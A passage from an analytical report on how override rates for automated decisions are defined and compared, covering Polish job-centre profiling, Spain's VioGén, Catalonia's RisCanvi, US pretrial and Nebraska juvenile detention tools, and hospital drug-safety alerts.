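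Standardisation also does not fix the problem in the formula. If Sites A and C had the same mix of claims, both would still have an override rate of 10%.

### Published figures from several countries

The following figures come from systems in use between 2014 and 2026. Only one row gives an explicit override rate for a public body's decisions, and that rate is based on early statistics.

| System | Published figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
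|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | Just under 1% overridden | Clerks' rejections of the assigned profile | "Cases", for an unstated period |
| VioGén, Spain | About 95% unchanged | Scores that police did not raise | Risk scores, with no split between first assessments and later ones |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | 95% or more matching | Validators' agreement with the tool's risk level | "Cases", in an official's estimate |
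| VeriPol, Spain, 2022 | 511 complaints judged false | Police conclusions about complaints | 3,762 complaints analysed |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 3% rejected | Users' refusals to permit a single action | Permission requests that users still saw |

The Polish figure is an average over almost 350 towns and cities. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while staff elsewhere treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some offices may therefore have had override rates much higher than 1%.

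Eticas takes the 95% figure for VioGén from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and describes it sometimes as the share of scores that officers left unchanged and sometimes as the share of officers who left scores unchanged. The two shares could differ widely, since a few officers might make most of the changes. Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether anyone had measured it again. A new protocol and platform, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the figure should not be used to describe current practice.

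Spain's Interior Ministry dismissed the Eticas audit because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The small sample is a fair objection to general claims about women's experiences, but not to the 95% figure, which did not come from the interviews.

Repeated assessments probably raise the agreement rate. By January 2025, police had made about 7.1 million assessments for some 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each. Under the rules that Eticas describes, police reassessed a medium-risk case every 30 days and a low-risk case every 60. If nothing had happened since the last visit, they would usually have little reason to change the score. An override rate based only on first assessments could be considerably higher or lower than 5%.

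RisCanvi's 95% agreement rate and VioGén's similar figure measure different things. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, gave AlgorithmWatch the RisCanvi figure as an estimate of how often the tool and its validators agree. The validators are around 100 of the 750 staff who work with the tool daily. It is also unclear how the estimate treats the tool's five separate risk ratings. If validators changed 5% of individual ratings, and each change was independent of the others, they would change at least one rating in about 23% of full assessments.

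The low override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia may also leave out cases where staff changed the inputs instead of overriding the result, because in all three places staff fill in the form the tool uses to calculate its result. A Spanish officer who thinks a woman is in danger can mark more risk factors as present, and then has no need to raise the score.

VeriPol, a tool Spanish police used to look for false robbery reports, has no known override rate. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) reports that police judged 511 complaints false, but not how many the tool had marked as false. The override rate would be 0% if the tool had marked exactly those 511, and 100% if it had marked all the others instead.

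No two rows in the table can be used to rank the people involved. VioGén's override rates could be compared over time if the ministry published changes by version and type of assessment. The two bail courts differ, but they are the most comparable pair in the table because both studies report overrides separately for each kind of recommendation.

### Comparing experiments

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties, since researchers usually know the right answers and can control what each participant sees. Their results still vary greatly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving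 the AI's input.

Hedges' *g* puts different measures on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two by itself.

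An individual site can learn little from these averages because the results varied so widely. In the comparison between the human-AI combination and the better of the two alone, I², the estimated share of variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97.7%. Much of the difference depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance (*g* = −0.54).

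In one of the experiments they describe, participants from the same pool used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with AI reached 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and people with AI reached 90%. The AI's error share in the formula was 27% both times, but the participants' changes to its answers lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. A detection rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same kind of people and equally accurate software.

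Results also depend on who takes part. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), an experiment based on RisCanvi, participants recruited for their background made more accurate predictions than crowd workers on the same tasks under the same conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their meta-analysis combines experiments on doctors, students and crowd workers, and that some experiments tested accuracy on 500 images and others on 15. They add that researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those for which organisations use AI. The meta-analysis is good evidence that human review does not reliably improve on software, but it is not a basis for predicting whether review will help in a particular benefits office.

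Later research has found large gains from pooling the answers of people and AI systems. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the combined answers were more accurate than those of either alone. The two made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This does not contradict the meta-analysis, because neither the people nor the AI systems make the final decision when answers are pooled. Pooling also produces no overrides to count, so the finding is little evidence of how well a doctor would do with the power to reject an AI's diagnosis.

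### What low and high rates mean

People usually read a low override rate as evidence of either a good system or officials who aren't checking its outputs. An independent estimate of the system's error share, for example from rechecking a random sample, can help distinguish the two. Officials can't catch more errors than the number of overrides they make, so the error detection rate is at most the override rate divided by the error share. If officials override 1% of outputs and 5% are wrong, they catch at most one error in five. If only 0.5% are wrong, they could be catching all of them.

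In Poland, a lack of real review is a more likely explanation for the low override rate than accurate profiling. AlgorithmWatch reports that, in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. The country's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. These findings don't show exactly how often the profiles were wrong, and a centre might have found an accurate profile useless because it had no money for the support that went with it. But staff with such a low opinion of the tool are unlikely to have agreed with it 99% of the time on the merits. Lack of time and fear of supervisors are better explanations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal,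 so appeals could not correct the errors staff missed either.

The evidence on VioGén is more mixed. Martínez Cristóbal argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgment because of automation bias. The Star cites a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. The tool had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, and officers had the power to raise those scores. But the review covered only women who had died, so it cannot show how often scores are wrong in general, or whether officers had information at the time that should have changed their minds.

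A high override rate can mean either an attentive reviewer or a bad system. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) assumes the second when it compares its own results with published override rates for drug-safety alerts, treating those rates as a close approximation of the share of false alerts. This is true only if clinicians reject every false alert and accept every valid one, or if their two kinds of mistake cancel out. The paper notes that frequent, poor-quality alerts tire clinicians and raise override rates. Tired clinicians may also dismiss valid alerts.

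Both readings also leave out the reviewer who is too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check other systems' recommendations, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. If 3% of the recommendations were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would override 59% of all recommendations, and about 95% of those overrides would be mistakes.

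An estimate of the error share helps here too. When the override rate exceeds the error share, the difference is the minimum share of outputs that reviewers wrongly overrode. Site C overrides 10% of refusals although only 3% are wrong, so its officials wrongly override at least 7% of all refusals, even if they catch every error. An office can get a usable estimate with fairly little work. If experts recheck 400 randomly chosen outputs and find that 5% are wrong, the true share is probably within about two percentage points of that.

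A change within one office is easier to interpret than a difference between two offices. If the override rate halves while the software, the rules and the mix of cases stay the same, the reviewers' behaviour has probably changed. They may be catching fewer errors or making fewer false overrides, and the office would need planted errors or a panel to find out which.

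## Shared override measures in American pretrial and juvenile detention

American courts and juvenile agencies are a promising place to look for comparable override rates because many of them use similar tools to decide whether to hold or release someone the police have just arrested. The tool is usually a point scale. Staff add up points for facts such as the seriousness of the charge and any missed court dates, and the total leads to a recommendation. In Nebraska, the recommendation is to send a juvenile home without restrictions at 5 points or fewer and to a locked facility at 12 or more.

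### Two rates for adult courts

Pretrial services agencies assess defendants, advise the court on release and supervise many of the people it frees. In 2010, a national network of their directors decided that the agencies needed consistent data on their own performance. The result was the National Institute of Corrections' *Measuring What Matters* (2011), a short set of definitions from a branch of the US Justice Department. Two of its measures concern overrides:

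recommendation rate = agency recommendations that follow the risk assessment ÷ all agency recommendations

concurrence rate = defendants whose release or detention matches their assessed risk ÷ all defendants eligible for release

The recommendation rate shows how often the agency follows the score, and the concurrence rate shows how often the court does. If an agency's recommendation rate is 90%, its staff overrode the tool in the other 10% of cases. The concurrence rate leaves out people the court cannot legally release, such as those held on a probation warrant or for another jurisdiction, because including them would add overrides that no judge chose.

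A court's order can differ from the assessment in some details and still concur with it, but the overall level of supervision must be comparable. If the recommendation is release without conditions and the judge orders weekly reporting, the order does not concur.

The definition compares the court's decision with the assessed risk, but the National Institute of Corrections tells agencies to collect data on their own recommendations and the court's decisions. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 recommendations and overrides the score in 100 of them. The court accepts all 100 overrides and rejects 50 of the other recommendations. The concurrence rate is 85% if the agency compares the court's decisions with the scores, but 95% if it compares them with its own recommendations. An agency that often overrides the tool could therefore report high concurrence even if the court's decisions seldom match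 the scores.

The 2011 document treats concurrence as a sign of success because it shows that courts are matching supervision to risk. Under the oversight laws described at the start, a reviewer who always agreed with the system would raise doubts about whether anyone was reviewing its outputs. The document also accepts that judges consider factors that most tools leave out, such as the strength of the evidence. A court with 100% concurrence may be ignoring those factors.

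### What the 5% to 15% range rests on

The first edition set no acceptable override rate. It called universal targets impractical because defendants, courts and local practices vary so much, and advised agencies to set their own targets, using roughly the past two years' performance as a guide. Its appendix lists three agencies' measures, none of which is a recommendation or concurrence rate. The closest are Kentucky's target release rates of 85% for low-risk defendants, 75% for moderate-risk and 50% for high-risk.

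The second edition also calls universal targets impractical, but it advises agencies to override between 5% and 15% of recommendations, with about as many overrides towards leniency as towards strictness. It says an override should move a defendant by no more than one level, and a supervisor should approve it.

The directors' revision process suggests that this range reflects professional experience more than research on outcomes. According to the National Institute of Corrections' *Measuring What Matters* page for the second edition, they held discussions and surveyed directors whose agencies already collected performance data to learn which measures "work" in practice and which caused problems. Such a survey cannot show that agencies make better decisions when they override 10% of recommendations than when they override 25%, though it can identify measures that agencies find usable.

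No single range could suit every tool. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, an agency that meets the 5% minimum must wrongly override at least 3% of all outputs. If the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, an agency that stays below 15% must leave at least half of the errors uncorrected. The advice to balance strict and lenient overrides doesn't suit every tool either, because staff should make more lenient overrides when a tool is consistently too harsh. The range is more useful as a prompt to investigate. An agency with a 40% override rate should find out whether the tool is poor, the staff distrust it, or there is another cause.

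Agencies have only partly adopted the override measures. In the second edition's survey, 53.7% of agencies tracked concurrence. The share among all agencies is probably lower if the survey covered only those that already collected performance data. The Government Performance Lab's *Measuring Pretrial Success* (2024) reports that many agencies base their success metrics on the national document, but the metrics the report describes are the shares of released defendants who appear in court and who avoid new charges, neither of which requires counting overrides.

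Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to Pretrial Performance Measures*, written for local officials, lists agreement between recommended and ordered release conditions as an example of a *process measure*, which helps to explain results. The first edition classed agreement as an *outcome measure*, a result worth achieving for its own sake. The newer classification makes more sense, because agreeing with a score is worthwhile only if it leads to better or fairer decisions. But the guide puts most process measures on its optional list. It also lets local teams rename any measure and change its definition and calculation, so two counties could follow the guide and still publish agreement rates that can't be compared.

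### Indiana's version

Indiana, whose counties share one risk assessment tool, went further than most of this guidance by making both rates part of the minimum data for certifying a county's pretrial programme. *Indiana Pretrial Outcome and Performance Measures* (2022, revised 2023), from the Judicial Conference's Pretrial Committee, adapts the second edition and closes the gap in the definition of concurrence. In one of its examples, a low-risk defendant should be released without conditions under the county's rules, but the agency recommends supervision and the court agrees. Indiana counts this as an override by both. Counties may separately record whether the court followed the agency's recommendation.

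The formula uses the court's order on the date of the initial hearing, so the rate does not change if a judge changes the conditions a month later.

The two rates still depend on local policy, because Indiana compares each decision with the county's own release protocol as well as with the risk score. Suppose low-risk defendants should be released without conditions under County A's protocol, but should report by telephone once a week under County B's. If judges in both counties order weekly calls for every low-risk defendant, the concurrence rate for this group is 0% in County A and 100% in County B, even though the defendants' scores and treatment are the same.

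Counties also choose which defendants to assess, and the Pretrial Committee of the Judicial Conference expects these groups to be "markedly different" in some places. The committee promises to note the differences when the state combines the data. A county can meet the minimum standard without recording why its judges override the protocol.

### Counting overrides in juvenile detention

For juveniles, the most detailed shared guidance came from the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity that began a programme in 1993 to reduce unnecessary detention. By 2006, local agencies in more than 15 states had adopted scoring tools under the programme. Its practice guide, *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), distinguishes a *detain override*, in which staff detain a child whose score qualifies for release or for an alternative such as home confinement, from a *release override*, in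 which they release a child whose score qualifies for detention. Release overrides were rare at the programme's sites.

The guide defines the detain override rate as the number of release-eligible children whom staff detained, divided by all release-eligible children. Dividing by every child screened would understate the rate, because that total includes children whose scores already qualified them for detention.

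The foundation set no formal limit, but its advisers generally suggested that sites keep the detain override rate below 15% to 20%. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation that designed several early tools, proposed a maximum of 15%. Steinhart treats a rate above 25% as a sign that the screening process needs immediate repair, and reports that new sites often started above 50%. These figures are advice from practitioners, with no evidence that children or the public fare better when rates stay below them.

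The limits also apply to different rates. The pretrial range of 5% to 15% covers overrides in both directions as a share of all recommendations, while a 15% limit on detain overrides covers only one direction and a smaller group of cases. An agency could therefore exceed one limit while staying within the other.

Sites can also keep their override rates down by letting staff adjust the score. Many tools add points for aggravating circumstances, such as intoxication or several alleged offences, and deduct points for mitigating ones, such as a relative who can take the child home. Suppose a child has 8 points, the cutoff for detention is 10, and the screener thinks detention is necessary. The screener must record an override if the site doesn't allow aggravating points, but otherwise may be able to add 2 points and record a decision that follows the tool. Steinhart considers this an advantage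 because the score can then reflect relevant facts. However, a low override rate may show only that the tool leaves more room for judgment. Santa Clara County in California capped these adjustments at 3 points in either direction, while Multnomah County in Oregon let staff add up to 10 points or deduct up to 9.

Sites also differ in their lists of cases in which staff must detain a child regardless of the score, commonly because of a court order, a warrant or a firearm. A site with a long list could classify many detentions as mandatory that another site would record as overrides. Steinhart therefore advises keeping the list short.

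Staff should record a specific reason for every override and get a supervisor's approval. The guide recommends separate boxes for parents whom staff cannot find, parents who cannot come at once, and parents who refuse to take the child back. This is useful because the three problems have different remedies, and none of them means the tool misjudged the child's risk.

Agencies could still disagree about whether an override occurred, because they had no common definition of when detention begins. Some sites allowed a grace period of four or six hours. If a child with a low score waits five hours in a cell for a parent, a site with a four-hour limit records a detain override and one with a six-hour limit records a release. Steinhart discourages long grace periods and says a site should never count a night in a cell as a release.

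### Nebraska's override rate

Nebraska, for example, requires probation officers in all 12 of its districts to use the same tool for juveniles. The tool recommends one of four levels, from least to most restrictive: release without restrictions, release to an alternative such as electronic monitoring, "staff secure" detention (which relies on supervision by staff more than on locks), and secure detention. Officers can move a juvenile up or down with a supervisor's approval.

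*Analysis of the Nebraska Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (Moore and Hobbs, 2015) examined 1,812 screenings completed between September 2013 and August 2014. Officers overrode the tool in 45% of screenings. The detailed tables show that about 93% of these overrides were towards a stricter level. The report's summary gives 97%, but that figure matches only the overrides of juveniles who were then detained.

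According to the report, officers detained 578 of the 1,221 juveniles who scored for release, a detain override rate of 47% under the Casey guide's definition. Other counts in the report imply that only 1,181 scored for release, which would make the rate 49%. Either rate is almost double the level at which the guide calls for immediate repairs.

Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study*, analysed 5,604 screenings from July 2019 to June 2024. They counted 2,258 overrides, or 40%, but elsewhere put the override rate at 32%. Readers can also use their data to calculate the rate both the way the Casey guide recommends and the way it rejects. A few cases have missing data, so the totals differ slightly.

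| What counts as an override | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded override | 2,258 ÷ 5,604 | 40% |
| A move between three levels, with both kinds of detention merged | 1,800 ÷ 5,596 | 32% |
| Detention of a juvenile who scored for release | 1,067 ÷ 3,508 | 30% |
| The same detentions as a share of all screenings | 1,067 ÷ 5,596 | 19% |

The report does not explain the gap between 40% and 32%. It probably arises because the first row counts moving a juvenile from staff secure to secure detention as an override, while the second row merges the two levels and so does not count it. In the earlier data, 92 of the 813 overrides were moves of this kind.

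The size of the decline also depends on which rate is used. Overrides of any kind fell only from 45% to 40% between the two evaluations, but detain overrides fell from nearly half of release-eligible juveniles to 30%. The comparison is approximate because tables in the 2025 report differ slightly on how many juveniles scored at each level.

Nebraska's officers also departed from the rest of the national advice, which was written for adult agencies but fits this tool reasonably well. They raised the recommended level in 33% of screenings and lowered it in 7%, far from an even split. Of the 1,800 moves between the three merged levels, 318 skipped a level, including 290 juveniles who scored for unrestricted release but were detained. Overrides were common even though supervisors were supposed to approve every one, so an approval requirement does not by itself make them rare.

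### Comparing districts that share a tool

Override rates ranged from 13% in District 10 to about two-thirds in District 7, even though a statewide tool should remove many of the differences that make these rates hard to compare. The table gives figures for five of the districts, each as a share of that district's screenings.

| District | Recommended for detention | Brought in on a warrant | Moved to a stricter level | Moved to a more lenient level |
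|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3J | 50% | 51% | 55% | 4% |
| 4J | 47% | 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 7 | 62% | 31% | 65% | 2% |
| 9 | 42% | 38% | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 12% | 2% |

Districts 3J and 4J make the best comparison because together they handled more than half of the state's screenings, with similar shares of detention recommendations and almost identical shares of warrants. Officers in 3J moved juveniles to a stricter level about twice as often as officers in 4J, even though 4J had more juveniles who scored for unrestricted release and so gave its officers more opportunities to be stricter than the tool. The difference must come largely from something other than the mix of recommendations or the share of warrants.

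Between the evaluations, the total override rate fell from 47% to 38% in 4J but rose from 53% to 60% in 3J. Neither change was visible in the statewide rate, which fell modestly.

In District 7, the tool recommended detention in 62% of cases, and officers recorded stricter decisions than the tool recommended in 65%. Officers could have moved at most 38% of cases from release to detention or to a stricter form of release. If both figures are right, at least 27% of cases must therefore have moved from staff secure to secure detention. Some of these moves may reflect a lack of facilities. One officer told Hamilton and colleagues that their area had no staff secure facility, so they had to override whenever a juvenile scored for one.

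Other officers described overrides that also had little to do with the tool's estimate of risk. Some judges expected officers to detain anyone with a warrant. In other cases, shelters had no beds, police refused to drive a juvenile to an alternative placement, or the victim was a parent in the same home. A runaway from another state might score for unrestricted release, but officers had to hold the child until a parent arrived. Under the Casey guide, many of the warrant cases could have gone on a list of mandatory detentions. Nebraska counted these cases as overrides, so its rates combine disagreement with the tool and decisions in which officers felt they had no choice.

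Better records of reasons could separate the two, but in the 2013–14 data officers gave "other" as the reason for about two-thirds of the overrides that led to detention. Their notes usually mentioned a risk of flight, running away, a warrant or court order, or danger. Moore and Hobbs recommended clearer definitions and a state standard for override rates. They also found signs that officers had sometimes filled in the form after deciding to detain. In those cases the score could not have influenced the decision, and an officer could have chosen points to fit the decision.

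The scores were not fully comparable either. A violent felony adds 12 points, enough for secure detention on its own, while another felony adds 6. Officers described two juveniles riding in the same stolen car who received different scores because one officer considered the offence violent and the other did not. If both juveniles went to detention, one decision could appear as an override and the other as agreement. Officers could also add a point for an "other" aggravating factor, which some admitted using quite freely.

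The scoring rules also affect which offences attract overrides. A juvenile charged with a violent felony usually starts at or near the highest level, which leaves officers little room to be stricter, while most of those charged with minor offences start near the bottom and can only be moved up. This helps explain why felonies made up 86% of cases that officers moved to a more lenient level, but only 25% of those they moved to a stricter one. These percentages alone don't show that officers were lenient on serious crime and harsh on minor offences.

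With the shared tool, every district used the same form and the same recommended levels, and recorded the direction of each override. That was enough to identify 3J as an outlier and rule out some explanations. To find the cause, the state would need consistent scoring and would have to separate overrides that officers chose from those forced by a court order or the lack of a facility.

### Whether the overrides improved predictions

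Hamilton and colleagues also asked whether the tool was more accurate when officers agreed with it. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which for missed court dates is the chance that a juvenile who missed court had a higher score than one who did not. An AUC of about 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The researchers treated 0.64 as the minimum acceptable AUC, though they took that standard from tools for convicted people and expected detention tools to do somewhat worse.

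They followed juveniles for six months. The following results are for those who spent no more than 72 hours in detention.

| Cases | Missed court | New case for an offence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Officer followed the tool | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Officer overrode the tool | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Overall, juveniles with higher scores were slightly less likely to get into trouble. Among those who scored for detention, 3% missed court, compared with 5% at each lower level. The tool predicted slightly better in cases where officers overrode it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that officers tended to override the tool when it was most accurate, and so made "an already poor prediction slightly worse". They found this pattern most clearly for Black juveniles, and suggest that overrides placed too many of them at stricter levels.

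The tool's poor overall result is a good reason to redesign it, but the conclusion about officers does not follow. The study calculated an AUC for the tool's score but made no equivalent test of the officers' decisions. The pattern could also arise if supervision prevents some of the trouble the score predicts. Suppose that, without supervision, 10% of low-scoring juveniles and 20% of high-scoring ones would miss court, and that electronic monitoring cuts each rate by three-quarters. If officers follow the tool and monitor only the high scorers, 10% of the low scorers miss court but only 5% of the high scorers do, so the tool's predictions look backwards. If officers override every recommendation and monitor only the low scorers, the rates are 2.5% and 20%, and the tool looks excellent, even though it is equally good in both cases.

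Real overrides are less regular than this, but the same effect could explain at least part of the difference in the table. Selection could explain more of it, because a judge who releases a high-scoring juvenile within 72 hours may know something reassuring that the score leaves out. The numbers are also small, since only about 4% of juveniles missed court, and the report gives no margins of error for the AUCs. Causal studies of judges, such as those described earlier, are better suited to this question because they compare similar defendants who received different decisions.

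The earlier evaluation of the same tool was more favourable. Moore and Hobbs cautiously concluded that the tool seemed to predict well, because 93% of released juveniles with a scheduled hearing attended it and 91% of all those released had no new offence before the next hearing. But most juveniles would probably have attended court whatever their score, so high success rates do not show that the tool distinguishes safer juveniles from riskier ones. The follow-up periods also differed, averaging about 40 days in the first evaluation and six months in the second.

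The 2025 results also make it hard to defend a low override rate as a goal in itself. Hamilton and colleagues cite a best-practice limit of 10%, from a 2012 guidebook on juvenile risk assessment, and note that every district exceeded it. If officers had met that limit, they would mostly have been following a tool whose scores predicted no better than chance. Juveniles with the same score would have received more consistent treatment, which has some value, and fewer who scored for release would have gone to detention. But the state would have had no reason to expect the juveniles it detained to be the most likely to miss court or reoffend.

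## Override measurement in hospitals

Most counts of overrides in hospitals come from the software doctors use to order drugs. When a doctor enters a drug and dose, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of safety rules, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. At Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, for example, the alerts covered overdoses, duplicate orders and drugs that interact, as van der Sijs (2009) explains in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Most alerts follow fixed rules. Ordering two drugs listed as a harmful combination triggers an alert even if the patient has taken them together for years.

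A doctor overrides an alert by confirming the order despite it. Unlike in a court or a benefits office, the doctor decides first and the software then issues the alert. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread has an override rate of 100%, while an official who approves every automated decision unread has a rate of 0%. A high rate can therefore be a sign of inattention in a hospital, as a low rate can be in a benefits office. Some of the doctors who complained about the Rotterdam system admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

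The log can also record an override when the doctor has followed the advice. Many drug interaction alerts recommend monitoring the patient, for instance by measuring a drug's level in the blood. A doctor who confirms the order and then books the test has followed the alert, but the software records an override because the order did not change.

### Published override rates

The standard early review is *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), by van der Sijs and three colleagues. They found 17 papers, nine of which gave override rates, and reported that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Serious overdose alerts were the main exception; doctors overrode about a quarter of them.

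Much of this variation may come from how hospitals classified their alerts. In a Canadian study, doctors overrode 35% of interaction alerts, but 84% of alerts in a separate "toxicity" category that also included some interactions. Hospitals also had no common scale of seriousness, so one hospital's "high-level" alert could be another's "medium". At a Boston teaching hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. The review also mentions a proposed maximum override rate of 40%, which its proposers did not explain. Like the limits in American detention screening, it seems to rest on professional opinion.

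*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest figure is uncertain. It comes from a study by Nanji and colleagues at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The 46.2% may be lower because it also covers other types of alert, but the review does not explain the difference. The review is also inconsistent about another study, of interaction alerts, giving its override rate as 89.4% in one part of the text and 71.7% in another.

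More recent studies have not narrowed the range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Researchers who observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) reports a rate of 61.9%, but for alerts that did not block the doctor's work and disappeared if the doctor revised the order. An alert counted as overridden if the doctor left it alone, so a doctor could override it without clicking anything and perhaps without noticing it.

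The design of an alert can affect whether doctors override it more than their opinion of the alert does. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Prescriptions for an unsuitable condition went through more often because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. If we count every prescription that went ahead as an override, the override rate for all alerts was about 67%. If the hospital had switched off the reminders, the rate would have been about 44%, even if doctors had responded to the other alerts in the same way.

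Patients' histories can have a similar effect. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had previously had such a painkiller and, by subtraction, about 4% for those who had not. Rheumatologists probably see many patients who already take these drugs, which could explain much of the gap between specialties. Ranking specialties by override rate would make the rheumatologists look careless without accounting for this difference in patients.

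### How studies judge whether an override was appropriate

Researchers usually judge whether doctors were right to dismiss alerts by taking a sample of overrides and reading the patients' charts. They first write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. For example, overriding a drug interaction alert might count as appropriate if the patient had already tolerated the combination. Reviewers, often a pharmacist and a doctor, then apply the criteria to each chart and settle their disagreements by discussion.

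The result resembles override precision, except that a chart reviewer may approve an override of an accurate alert because the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. In one study in the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases where the doctor had overridden a valid alert. Some studies therefore judge the alert and the response separately. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) does this for hospitals in Saudi Arabia. This helps a hospital decide what to fix. If the alert was irrelevant, the hospital should change the rule, but if the alert was useful and the doctor dismissed it without good reason, the problem may be the doctor's workload or the wording on the screen.

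Researchers measure how well the reviewers agree with a statistic called *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If two pharmacists each call 90% of overrides appropriate, they would agree on 82% of cases by judging at random in those proportions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. If each called 60% appropriate, chance agreement would be 52%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79.

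In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which they call excellent. Yet the studies' conclusions about the same type of alert differed widely. The review's figures below are all for interaction alerts.

| Setting | Overrides judged appropriate | Reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient practices, 2009–11 (Nanji) | 12% | Physician, pharmacist and nurse | 0.89 |
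| Primary care, 2009–11 | 68% | Pharmacist | 0.84 |
| Teaching hospital, 2009–12 (Nanji) | 62% | Physician and pharmacist | 0.96 |
| Intensive care, 2016–17 | 82% | Clinical pharmacist | 0.89 |
| Intensive care, 2016 | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Doctors in one intensive care unit are unlikely to have been right in four out of five overrides while those in another were never right. A high kappa means that reviewers in one team applied their criteria in the same way, but another team may have used different criteria. Suppose 100 doctors override an alert and give the reason "will monitor as recommended", one of the most common reasons in the review. One team accepts the stated reason, while another also requires the chart to show that the doctor ordered the recommended test. If 30 doctors ordered it, the first team reports that 100% of the overrides were appropriate and the second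 reports 30%, and both could have a perfect kappa.

The choice of sample also matters. The primary care figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), which drew 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most. There is no obvious way to tell whether their colleagues' overrides were better or worse.

The two studies by Nanji and colleagues are most useful for showing how overrides differ between types of alert. In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. In the hospital study, about 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but the share varied by type: 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, 26.4% for suggestions based on age and 2.2% for those based on kidney function. A hospital that knew only the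 60% average might reduce all its alerts equally. With the separate figures, it could reduce duplicate-drug alerts and investigate why doctors were ignoring suggestions based on kidney function.

A newer study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), sampled 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Including both groups lets reviewers find cases in which a doctor wrongly followed an alert, which a sample of overrides can't reveal. These cases matter because cancelling a suitable drug can also harm the patient. Of the 382 alerts, 7.3% were clinically relevant. That percentage applies to all of the hospital's alerts only if doctors overrode about half of them, or if alerts in the two groups were equally likely to be relevant. But if most alerts are irrelevant, careful doctors would override a very high proportion of them.

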